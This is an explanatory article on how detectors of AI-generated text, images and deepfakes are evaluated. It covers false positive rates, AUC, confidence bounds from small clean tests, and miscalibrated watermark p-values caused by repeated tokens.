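# Small test sets and strong claims in research on detecting AI-generated content

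## What detectors of AI-generated content claim, and how they are scored

A detector of AI-generated content, also called a provenance detector, is a tool for judging whether an AI system made a text, image, video or sound recording. Some detectors look for a watermark, a signal that developers hide in content when an AI system produces it. Others look for the traces that AI systems tend to leave in prose, pictures or voices. Papers about both kinds often report near-perfect results, with no false alarms in the test or a false alarm rate of one in a million or lower. The evidence for these figures can be anything from a count of errors on a few hundred essays to a calculation that involves no human-made items.

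### Three families of detector

A watermark detector looks for a signal that someone has already added to the content. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard example for text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the watermarking software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, splits the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list, and makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. The detector needs only the text and the rule for making the lists. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens, and calculates a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. If the z-score is above a threshold, such as 4, the detector labels the text as watermarked.

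Google DeepMind's system for pictures uses two neural networks (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025, *SynthID-Image*). An encoder adds an imperceptible watermark to the finished picture, and a decoder scores any picture for the presence of that mark. The developers set the threshold after training to get the false alarm rate they want. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the system can also abstain instead of giving a yes or no. A watermark detector detects only its own mark, so an essay from a model without the watermark should score no higher than an essay by a person.

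AI-text detectors work only from the finished text. Some run it through a language model and measure how predictable the words are, on the theory that machine prose is more predictable than human prose. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of both. Jabarian and Imas (2025), who audited four such tools in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, treat the output as a score between 0 and 1 and class everything at or above the threshold as AI-generated. An instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" is likely to read it as a probability, but Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that it may instead be a rescaled model score, a percentile in some reference collection, or the share of sentences that resemble AI prose.

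Deepfakes are images, videos or voice recordings that AI has fabricated or altered, often to make a real person seem to do or say something. A deepfake detector is usually a neural network trained on real and fake examples. It scores the whole file, or scores single frames of a video, and the software then combines the frame scores. If the result is above a set threshold, the detector labels the file "fake". In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, Srinivasan (2024) expected deepfakes to be easier to detect than AI-generated text, because pictures and sound can contain small imperfections that a machine can pick up and a person cannot.

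### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Each of these tools gives an item a score and compares it with a threshold, so researchers can evaluate them all with the same few measures. A negative is a test item that the detector should not flag. Negatives are human-made content for an AI-text or deepfake detector, and anything without the mark, including the output of other AI systems, for a watermark. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the detector flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-made or marked items that it flags.

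Raising the threshold lowers both TPR and FPR or leaves them unchanged, so an FPR means little without the threshold that produced it. In one part of their audit, the economists Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each tool and genre that maximised TPR minus FPR on the test texts. For Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, this threshold was 0.0021 on restaurant reviews and 1.0000 on novels. They intended this tuning to show each tool at its best, but a teacher with one essay and a fixed threshold cannot tune a tool this way.

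The FPR is the share of human-written essays that a detector wrongly flags, but it is also easily mistaken for the share of flagged essays that are human-written. A person looking at a flagged essay wants to know the second figure, which depends on how many of the essays come from AI. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays come from AI, it flags 95 of those and 495 of the others, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-generated. If half the essays come from AI, about 95% of the flagged essays are AI-generated.

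Many papers report the AUC (also written AUROC) instead of choosing a threshold. This is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI-made item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A detector can have an AUC near 1 and still be unusable. In the invented example below, two detectors score the same 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts, and the table shows how many texts receive each score.

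| Score | Detector A: human texts | Detector A: AI texts | Detector B: human texts | Detector B: AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 |
| 0.20 | 990 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Both detectors have an AUC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly drawn AI text scores higher than a randomly drawn human text 99% of the time. Suppose a university will tolerate at most one false accusation per 1,000 human texts. With detector B, it can set the threshold at 0.5 and catch 990 of the AI texts without flagging any human texts. Detector A gives ten human texts the highest scores of all, so any threshold low enough to catch one AI text also flags those ten, for an FPR of 1%. To stay within its limit, the university has to move the threshold above 0.95, where detector A flags nothing. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is therefore 99% for detector B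 and zero for detector A. The AUC does not reflect this difference because FPRs below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the curve's horizontal axis.

Real tools show the same pattern in a milder form. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran nine AI-text detectors on 1,440 human and 720 machine-written documents from a public benchmark. On unaltered text, RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing program, had the highest AUC, 0.874. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, had an AUC of 0.854. But at an FPR of 1%, Binoculars caught 74% of the machine-written texts and RADAR caught 24%, so anyone who used AUC to choose a tool for accusing people would have picked the less suitable one. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) also describes detectors with similar AUCs, one of which does better at low FPRs.

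The usual remedy is to report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. Shill and Nandi set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on half of the human documents, so that about 1% of them lay above it, and then measured everything on the other half. The procedure is sound, but it leaves few documents to determine the threshold. With 720 of the 1,440 human documents used to set it, about seven determine where the 1% threshold falls, and fewer than one would determine a 0.1% threshold.

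Researchers have been moving toward measures that focus on low FPRs. Gowal and colleagues found AUC "not sensitive enough" for image watermarks because they care about FPRs far below 1%. Perrone and Romano (2026), who built the AI-text benchmark *ARB*, use TPR at 1% FPR as their main measure and AUC as a secondary one, because false accusations can seriously harm human authors. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) supplements the ordinary AUC with a compromise, the partial AUC, which averages the TPR over FPRs from 0 to 5%, though that range still includes rates that are high for a school.

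A detector with an excellent AUC can still have a badly set threshold or perform poorly on other material. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh text, describes a detector that ranked passages almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, but had its threshold in the wrong place. In tests with *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for running detectors of text, audio and images, the AUC of Fast-DetectGPT, a well-known text detector, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on a single dataset when the researchers switched from one AI model's writing to another's.

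### Counted, calculated and proved error rates

A paper can state a low FPR on three quite different grounds.

The simplest way to estimate a detector's false positive rate (FPR) is to run it on real negatives, meaning content made by humans, and count how many it flags. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram on 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020, and it wrongly flagged almost none. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, ran its detector on 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before the release of ChatGPT and reported an FPR below 1% for whole documents, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Counting requires no theory of how the detector works. The claims a counted rate can support depend on how many negatives were tested, which an upper confidence bound makes exact, and on whether they resemble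 the content the detector will be used on.

A calculated rate comes from a model of how negatives score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not need to test human text to state that a threshold of z = 4 gives an FPR of 3 in 100,000. They assumed that a writer who doesn't know the lists picks green tokens at the rate expected by chance, and then applied standard statistics. The same assumption yields a p-value for a single text, which is the probability that a negative would score at least as high. Their opening example is a watermarked passage of 36 tokens, with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list at each step. The passage has 28 green tokens, where 9 would be expected by chance, so its p-value is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

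Nobody could confirm that rate by counting, because a tester would need some 17 trillion human texts to expect one error. The rate is also only as accurate as the assumption behind it, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues name a case in which that assumption fails. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name many times will contain far more green tokens than chance predicts, and the detector may flag it. They suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. Gowal and colleagues regard low false positive rates simulated from an assumed distribution as misleading, and rely on large datasets instead.

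Detectors can produce p-values without assuming a distribution. PPC Land describes SynthID's as coming from a comparison with held-out samples, both watermarked and unwatermarked. But with n unwatermarked samples, the smallest p-value this kind of comparison can produce is 1/(n + 1), so a one-in-a-million result requires about a million of them.

The third ground is proof. The designers of a watermark derive an upper bound on the FPR from explicit conditions, typically that the secret key is random and that whoever made the unmarked content did so independently of the key. If those conditions hold, the bound applies to every possible negative, including kinds that no tester thought to collect. The proof does not establish that a deployed system meets the conditions.

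Proofs also set limits on what detectors can achieve. Schnell presents a standard result that, when human and AI texts are equally common, no detector that sees only the finished text can have an average error below half the overlap between the two sources. This overlap is calculated by taking, for each possible text, the smaller of the probabilities that the human source and the AI source would produce it, and adding these up. A watermark changes what the AI system writes, which can shrink the overlap. This is probably part of the reason the most extreme error rates appear in papers on watermarks.

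### Attackers

None of these grounds accounts for an attacker. A detector can have an FPR of one in a million on ordinary photographs even if a program can forge the mark on any photograph in a second, because the negatives never included forged items. Srinivasan therefore lists accuracy, resistance to evasion and resistance to forgery as separate criteria. The two attacks on watermarks are removal, which makes marked content pass as unmarked, and forgery, which makes unmarked content pass as marked.

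Gowal and colleagues also distinguish robustness from security. They measure robustness as average detection over everyday changes such as compression, cropping and photo filters. Security concerns the worst change a malicious person could find, and they consider the problem of training against it largely unsolved. A high average is little evidence of how a detector handles that worst case. Evidence for security has to come from adaptive attackers, who know how the particular detector works and design an attack for it.

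### Who relies on the figures

Turnitin licenses its software to more than 16,000 institutions with over 71 million students, according to Undark (2025). Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, its vice provost Davis (2026) calculated that a 1% false positive rate (FPR) would mean about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 assessments the university had run through Turnitin in one term. This is a slight overestimate, since the FPR applies only to assessments that students wrote themselves. Davis also reports that a third of the university's hearing cases over AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026), a former developer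 of plagiarism software, warns that a university may lose in court if it defends an accusation using only the detector's score.

CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) notes that Pangram is popular among journalists, and Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) reports that it has been credited with helping to sink a lucrative book deal and exposing AI use at two major American newspapers. For platforms, the difficulty is the volume of content to check. Gowal and colleagues expect watermark decoders to check most content shared on the web. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a platform that checked a billion unmarked images would mislabel a million of them as watermarked.

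The two kinds of error hurt different people. A false accusation hurts the student or writer accused, like the ghostwriter in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), whose prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged a sample she says she wrote herself. A missed fake hurts the reader it deceives, the classmate who did the work unaided, or the person whose face is in the video. Jabarian and Imas conclude that the threshold should be higher where false accusations do more harm and lower where misses do. They propose that an institution first set the highest FPR it will accept, then compare how much each detector catches. Srinivasan thinks even a 1% FPR is too high for many uses, including education.

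All of this depends on knowing the false positive rate (FPR). In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a teacher reports running 278 student responses from before ChatGPT through Pangram. It rated all of them human-written, a counted FPR of zero. Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead calculated an FPR of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ from 36 tokens and an assumption. Whether either figure is good enough for the way people use it depends on how much evidence supports it.

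## What zero errors in a small test can show

### The bound after a clean result

The teacher who ran 278 student responses through Pangram saw no false positives, but a detector that makes occasional mistakes could produce the same result. Suppose a detector has a true FPR of p, and a tester draws n human texts independently from the kind of writing the detector will be used on. The detector classifies each text correctly with probability 1 − p, so it classifies all of them correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. With 278 texts, that probability is 6% if the FPR is 1% and 0.4% if it is 2%.

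The upper confidence bound is the FPR at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With zero false positives in 278 texts, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 1.07%. If the true rate were any higher, the teacher would have seen at least one false positive more than 95% of the time.

For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on medical risk, credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors. After six months, none of the 100 patients has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is probably low, but by this rule it could be as high as 3%.

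| Negatives tested, none flagged | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Bound as a frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1 in 34 |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% | 1 in 67 |
| 500 | 0.597% | 0.6% | 1 in 167 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 1 in 334 |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 1 in 3,339 |
| 3 million | 0.00009986% | 0.0001% | 1 in a million |

Watermark developers have run tests on as many as 100,000 texts, and zero errors in a test that large would lower the upper bound on the error rate to about 3 in 100,000. Higher confidence requires more data for the same bound. In *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, slides for a workshop on biometric testing, Iyer (2015) replaces the 3 with 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%.

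The 1.5% bound from 200 clean texts is an upper limit on the detector's FPR, not an estimate of its likely value. Someone who already has good evidence of a much lower rate can keep believing it, since the clean result is consistent with it. But in that case the earlier evidence supports the claim, and the 200 texts add very little.

### When there are some errors

If the detector does flag some negatives, the same reasoning leads to the exact binomial bound, which statisticians also call the Clopper–Pearson bound. With x false positives among n negatives, the upper bound is the p at which x or fewer false positives would have a 5% chance:

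Σ (from i = 0 to x) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. When x = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − p)^n, which gives the formula above. One false positive in 200 texts gives an upper bound of 2.35%, and two give 3.11%. For a two-sided interval, testers usually allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side. One false positive in 200 then gives a range from 0.013% to 2.75%, a more than 200-fold difference.

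The textbook margin of error, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed error rate, is useless when a detector makes no errors in a test. The standard error is estimated as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of texts. When p is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the interval is 0 ± 0 however many texts the tester used.

Measuring an error rate takes more data than showing that it is below some limit. People who test fingerprint, face and voice recognition use a rule of 30, under which they need about 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. A count of k rare errors has a standard deviation of about √k, or 1/√k of the count. The margin for 90% confidence is 1.645 standard deviations, which for 30 errors is 1.645/√30, or 30% of the count.

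Iyer turns this into sample sizes by dividing 30 by the expected error rate, which gives 3,000 trials for 1% and 30,000 for 0.1%. By the same arithmetic, a rate of one in a million needs 30 million trials. Tighter margins require more errors, and estimating a rate to within 10% with 95% confidence takes 386. Iyer also warns against reading the rule as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors turn up, because the sample size then depends on chance. Both rules have long been standard in biometrics, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (2006), the British edition of the international standard, covers them in an annex on test size.

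### Hoeffding's inequality and the zeros in CORE-BREW

Some papers on watermarks use a different formula for sample size. *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), which presents a text watermark that can carry a short message such as a user's ID, justifies its measured FPRs with Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality states that the chance that the observed rate in n samples differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). To guarantee that this chance is at most 5%, n has to be at least ln(40)/(2ε²), or about 1.84/ε².

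| FPR to rule out | Negatives needed if none is flagged, exact bound | Negatives needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.84 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 184 million |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 1.8 trillion |

Hoeffding's inequality is correct, but at low error rates it requires a much larger sample than necessary. It holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it must allow for the largest possible variance, 1/4, which occurs when an event happens half the time. An error that happens once in 1,000 trials has a variance of about 0.001, some 250 times smaller, but the inequality doesn't take this into account. As a result, the sample it requires grows in proportion to 1/ε², while the exact requirement grows in proportion to 1/ε. The comparison slightly favors the exact bound, since 299 negatives are enough only if the detector flags none of them, and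 a detector with a true FPR near 1% would probably flag some.

Kim and colleagues use a better bound for another purpose in the same appendix. It is a Chernoff bound, which takes the size of the rate into account and, for zero errors, reduces to the exact formula, (1 − p)^n.

CORE-BREW's reported FPR on unedited text is 0.0000 ± 0.0000, which makes a small test look more precise than it is. The second figure is the standard deviation across repeated runs, and it is zero whenever every run is free of false positives, however small the runs are. The rates in the tables fit three runs of 200 texts each. For example, one false positive among 600 texts would give 0.0017 ± 0.0024, an entry that appears several times. If that reading is right and the 600 texts are independent, the zeros support an FPR below 0.5%. That is a respectable result for a research prototype, though a watermark with an FPR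 of 0.1% would produce the same zeros more than half the time.

### An audit that relied on 200 texts

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, studied how often AI search tools cite AI-written pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, collected the text of 19,154 cited pages, and ran it through Pangram. Pangram labelled 3,056 of the pages, about 16%, as AI-generated or likely to be.

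Allaham and Diakopoulos first tested Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts from RAID, a public benchmark for AI-text detectors. The texts were all from before 2022, with 50 each of research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. Neither detector flagged any of them. Allaham and Diakopoulos report a "zero false positive rate" and call it relatively consistent with the vendors' figure of roughly 1 in 10,000.

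Zero false positives in 200 examples is consistent with an FPR of 1 in 10,000, but also with much higher rates. A detector with an FPR of 1 in 10,000 would make no errors on this test 98% of the time, and one with an FPR of 1 in 200, fifty times higher, would still make none 37% of the time. The test supports an FPR below 1.5% overall, and below 5.8% for any one of the four kinds of text, since each has only 50 examples.

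The test of 200 texts is good enough for the main finding. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 1.5% of all 19,154 pages, about 285 of the 3,056 flagged pages would be errors, and the share of AI-generated citations would fall only from 16% to about 14.5%. Testing 10,000 texts would have changed little, provided the 200 texts were a fair sample of what the search tools cite.

The findings about particular websites needed a larger test. Pangram flagged 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages (1.3%) and 44 of 1,078 pages from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers (4.1%). Both rates are below 5.8%, the highest false positive rate that the 200-text test allows for Wikipedia pages and for research abstracts, so it can't rule out that every flag was a mistake. This matters because Allaham and Diakopoulos draw attention to AI-generated material on government websites and name PubMed Central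 as one of its two main sources. If the vendors' figure of 1 in 10,000 is right, nearly all of the flags are correct, but that conclusion depends on the vendors' own testing. The audit would have needed to test roughly 2,400 human-written Wikipedia pages without an error to show independently that no more than about a tenth of the Wikipedia flags were false.

### Thresholds set on a few negatives

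The calculations so far treat the threshold as given, but researchers often choose it using a small set of negatives. In *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) measured how well eight image watermarks survive ordinary AI editing, such as a request to change the background. These watermarks hide their signal in the random noise an image generator starts from, or in a reconstruction of that noise. For most of the watermarks, Lee and Cho set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from 100 unmarked images, aiming for an FPR of 1%.

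They then kept those thresholds and ran the detectors on 500 new unmarked images. For the five watermarks with one score per image, the false positive rate ranged from 1.7% for Tree-Ring to 3.4% for PRC. Each figure is an average over unaltered images and seven kinds of distortion, such as blurring and compression.

Some of this excess was predictable. Lee and Cho set the threshold at the 99th percentile of 100 scores, which by their calculation lies just above the second-highest score. A new unmarked image's score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, and in two of those places it is above the old second-highest score. The expected FPR is therefore about 2 in 101, or twice the target, even though exactly one of the original 100 images lies above the threshold.

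Which images happen to be in the sample matters even more. Under the same assumptions, the true FPR of such a threshold has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.4% and 4.7%, and a 74% chance of exceeding 1%. Using the highest of the 100 scores instead would give an FPR of about 1% on average, but the FPR would still vary widely from one set of images to the next.

Lee and Cho found and reported this problem themselves, and they tried using more images to set the thresholds. They set thresholds on 500 of the 600 images, measured the FPR on the other 100, and repeated this until every image had been used to measure the FPR. The average FPRs were then between 0.8% and 1.2%. With thresholds from all 600 images, the detection rates at the main settings changed by at most 4.2 percentage points. No two watermarks that had been at least two points apart changed order, so 100 images were enough to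 rank them, although the "1%" label on the thresholds was wrong.

### Trials that are not independent

Every formula above assumes independent trials. For two of the watermarks, T2SMark and TAG-WM, Lee and Cho scored each of the 600 unmarked images with 100 different secret keys, which makes 60,000 scores. They warn that these are not 60,000 independent images. A picture whose texture resembles the watermark under one key may also resemble it under others, so its 100 scores can partly repeat the same information.

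The usual correction is to work out an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision. With m scores per image and a correlation of ρ between scores for the same image, it is:

effective n = (total scores) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent scores ranges from 60,000, if the scores for each image are unrelated (ρ = 0), to 600, if they are identical (ρ = 1). A correlation of 0.1 reduces it to about 5,500. If none of the scores had crossed the threshold, the upper bound would have been 0.005% with 60,000 independent trials and 0.5% with 600.

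The FPR also varied by key, from 0 to 2.83%. For TAG-WM, the differences between keys were larger than chance would explain in four of the eight image conditions. A company that uses one key gets that key's FPR, not the average over 100 keys. Lee and Cho give no binomial confidence interval for their overall average of 2.25% because it combines repeated measurements of the same images, so there is no single count of independent trials.

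Iyer gives the same warning about biometric tests that reuse the people enrolled in the system. Comparing every pair among 1,000 fingerprints produces 499,500 comparisons, but one unusual finger is in 999 of them. Similarly, if the teacher's 278 responses came from 30 students answering a handful of questions, a detector that works well on those students' style could get all the responses right for that reason alone, and the bound of 1.07% would be too low.

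### What the differences mean for 50,000 essays

The difference between an FPR of 1% and one of 0.01% matters more when the detector judges more people. Suppose a university checks 50,000 essays a year with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written ones. The table compares a year in which AI wrote 20% of the essays with a year in which it wrote 2%.

| FPR | False flags, 20% AI-written | Share of flags that are false | False flags, 2% AI-written | Share of flags that are false |
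|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4.3% | 490 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 0.4% | 49 | 5.2% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 0.04% | about 5 | 0.5% |

At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the university wrongly flags hundreds of essays each year, and when few students use AI, more than a third of its flags are false. At 0.01%, it could investigate every false flag by hand. The university cannot tell which of these rates its detector has from a test with no false flags on 200 human-written texts. That result is consistent with an FPR as high as 1.49%, which would mean about 595 false flags in the first year. Ruling out an FPR above 0.1% takes about 3,000 human-written texts with no false flags, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes about 30,000.

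A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows over a degree. If errors are independent, a student who submits 40 honest essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag at an FPR of 1%, and a 4% chance at 0.1%. In practice, errors may well cluster on students whose style the detector tends to misclassify. Fewer students would then be flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly.

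### Counterexamples and rates

Small tests are much better at refuting strong claims than at supporting them. The claim that a detector never flags human writing covers every human-written text, so one confirmed false positive refutes it, but no number of correctly classified texts can prove it. The same is true of the claim that nobody can remove a watermark, which one successful removal would refute.

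A claim of a low error rate allows for some errors, so a single error is weaker evidence against it. If a detector's FPR really is 0.1%, a test on 200 texts has an 18% chance of producing at least one false positive. If the FPR is 1 in 10,000, as the vendors claim, the chance is only 2%. One error among Allaham and Diakopoulos's 200 texts would therefore have been real evidence against the vendors' number, even though zero errors were hardly any evidence for it.

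This works only if the tester chose the texts before seeing the results. If people tried thousands of speeches before finding a famous one that a detector labels as AI-generated, that example shows that false positives exist but not how common they are.

A few hundred texts are enough to show that a detector is very bad. In tests by Kim and colleagues, two older text watermarks at their default thresholds flagged most of the unmarked 500-token texts, and one had a false positive rate above 90%. Those thresholds were clearly unusable in that setting, even without a confidence interval.

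### Negatives unlike those met in use

A larger sample reduces the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from testing the wrong kind of material. If a detector produced no false positives on a million newspaper articles, the upper bound on its false positive rate for newspaper articles would be 3 in a million, but the test would give no bound for essays by students writing in their second language.

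The audit of AI search tools provides an example involving missed AI text rather than false positives. Allaham and Diakopoulos had current AI models write 200 texts in the same four categories as the human ones, and Pangram caught all of them. By the rule of three, it should miss at most 1.5% of such texts. They then collected 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news, and Pangram classed 33 of them, or 31%, as human-written. Chance cannot explain the gap, since the exact 95% interval for 33 out of 105 runs from about 23% to 41%. They could not confirm that AI had written every article, so the true miss rate may be lower. Either Pangram did far worse on articles from real websites than on the prepared texts, or those articles were not reliably labeled. A larger set of prepared texts would have revealed neither problem.

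People who test biometric systems have known about this for decades. In *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) distinguish three kinds of test: tests of algorithms on a fixed database, tests of whole systems in a simulated application, and tests in actual use. The last kind is the most relevant, but it is hard to repeat, and the tester often doesn't know the right answers. Even for tests on a fixed database, Mansfield and Wayman require data that the developers have not seen. RAID is public, so the developers of Pangram and GPTZero could have seen the 200 human texts.

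Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, argue that testers should report a broader uncertainty than sampling error, including doubt about whether the sample represents what they meant to measure. Their work responds to a question the US Biometric Consortium asked in 1994: why, as they put it in their slides, field performance differs from laboratory performance, "often by orders of magnitude".

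The watermark benchmark has a similar gap. It measures detection after AI editing, but Lee and Cho state that their unmarked images went through only the seven distortions, not the AI editors. The FPR of 1.7% to 3.4% therefore applies only to images that no AI editor has altered. A platform that checks AI-edited pictures would need the FPR on unmarked pictures edited in the same way, which a test on unedited pictures cannot provide, however large it is. For text, Kim and colleagues recommend checking the threshold on unmarked writing from the setting where the watermark will be used.

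## Calculated false positive rates for watermarks

By the rule of three, a tester needs about three million clean negatives to rule out an FPR above one in a million. Watermark developers usually calculate such low rates instead of measuring them. They can do this because an unmarked item's score depends partly on a secret key, which they pick at random. If they know how that random choice affects the score, they can work out how often an unmarked item will cross any threshold. Since 2023, several groups have checked these calculations on large collections of unmarked text and images, and many were wrong in their original form.

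### The green-list count

The green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues is the easiest one to work through. The developer decides how many previous tokens, h, go into the random seed along with the secret key, and what share γ of the vocabulary goes on the green list. The developer also sets δ, a constant that the software adds to the language model's raw score for each green token before converting the scores into probabilities. Adding δ shifts the choice strongly towards green tokens when many tokens are plausible, but hardly matters when one token is almost certain to come next.

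For a text with s green tokens out of T, the detector's z-score is:

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The formula rests on one assumption about unmarked text, which is that each token is green with probability γ, independently of all the others.

If a quarter of the vocabulary is on the green list, a text of 256 tokens contains 64 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √48, or 6.9. On a normal curve, one value in a million lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. Here, that cutoff is 64 + 4.75 × 6.9, or just under 97, so a detector with a nominal FPR of one in a million flags any text with at least 97 green tokens.

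This threshold is slightly too low even if the assumption holds. The number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution, whose upper tail is slightly heavier here than the normal curve's. The exact probability of 97 or more green tokens is 3.5 in a million, and the threshold would have to be 99 to bring the false positive rate below one in a million.

### What repetition does to the count

A much larger error comes from assuming that the tokens' colors are independent. The key and the previous token determine the green list, so under the same key, a token always has the same color when it follows the same previous token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed this out with their "Barack Obama" example, but the effect is easy to underestimate.

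Suppose an unmarked page of 256 tokens contains the dotted lines of a table of contents, and 128 of its tokens are dots that follow another dot. For a quarter of all keys, a dot after a dot is green. All 128 dots then count as green, and the other 128 tokens add about 32 more. The total of 160 has a z-score of 13.9 and a nominal p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For the remaining keys, all the dots are red, and the page has only about 32 green tokens. The detector flags this page for about a quarter of all keys, which is 250,000 times the nominal rate. Less repetition can also get a page flagged. With 44 copies of a green pair, 17% of the text, the expected green count is 97.

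Milder repetition also raises the false positive rate (FPR), and the relative increase is larger at stricter thresholds. If every context–token pair on the page appears exactly twice, the text contains only 128 independent draws, each counted double, so the standard deviation rises by a factor of √2. A threshold with a nominal FPR of 1% then has a real FPR of about 5%, while one with a nominal FPR of one in a million has a real FPR of about 6 in 10,000, some 600 times too high. A test on 500 such texts at the stricter threshold would produce no false positives almost three times in four.

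Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran tests of about that size. They used roughly 500 passages of about 200 tokens, taken from news-like web text, for each of twelve settings, and no human passage reached z = 4. The nominal FPR at that threshold is 3 in 100,000. Zero errors in 500 passages supports an upper bound of only 0.6%, nearly 200 times higher. News prose also contains few dotted lines.

### A check on 100,000 Wikipedia texts

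Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, noted that earlier work had checked false positive rates on only around 500 negatives. They ran the detectors on 256 tokens from each of 100,000 Wikipedia texts in many languages, using ten different keys, which gave a million results for each setting.

The tests covered the green-list watermark with γ = 1/4 and a second watermark proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In Aaronson's scheme, the key assigns each token in the vocabulary a random number r between 0 and 1 at every step, and the software picks the next token by favoring high numbers without changing the model's average behavior. The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens in the text. For both watermarks, the usual detector converts its score into a z-score and then into a p-value.

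If p-values are correct, 1% of negatives should have a p-value below 0.01, 0.1% should have one below 0.001, and so on. Fernandez and colleagues found much higher rates for both watermarks. The gap shrank as h grew, since longer sequences of tokens repeat less often. But they estimated that h would have to be well above 8 for the p-values to be reliable. Such a long context makes the watermark fragile, because changing a single token changes the lists for the next h tokens.

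One of the texts was an ordinary entry on a genus of thrips (tiny insects). It had a short sentence followed by a long run of line breaks, and the green-list detector with h = 2 gave it a p-value of 10⁻²¹. If the calculation had been right, the chance of finding even one p-value that low in a million results would have been about 10⁻¹⁵, so this one entry is strong evidence against the calculation.

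### Exact tests and single scoring

Fernandez and colleagues repaired the calculation in two steps. They first replaced the normal curve with the exact distribution of each score. For the green-list watermark, the p-value of s green tokens becomes:

p = Σ (from i = s to T) C(T, i) · γ^i · (1 − γ)^(T − i)

For Aaronson's watermark, the exact distribution is a gamma distribution, which is also skewed. With 256 tokens, the threshold that the normal curve gives for a false positive rate of one in a million has a true rate of about six in a million. The exact formulas narrowed the gap between calculated and measured rates, particularly at low false positive rates, but the measured rates were still too high because the formulas also assume independence.

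The second step was to score each combination of context and token only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested but not tested. On the page with the dotted lines, the 128 dots then count as a single token. Every scored combination is different, so the key colors each one separately and the independence assumption becomes reasonable. Fernandez and colleagues also tried skipping every repeated context, whatever token came after it, but this left fewer tokens to score and caught fewer marked texts.

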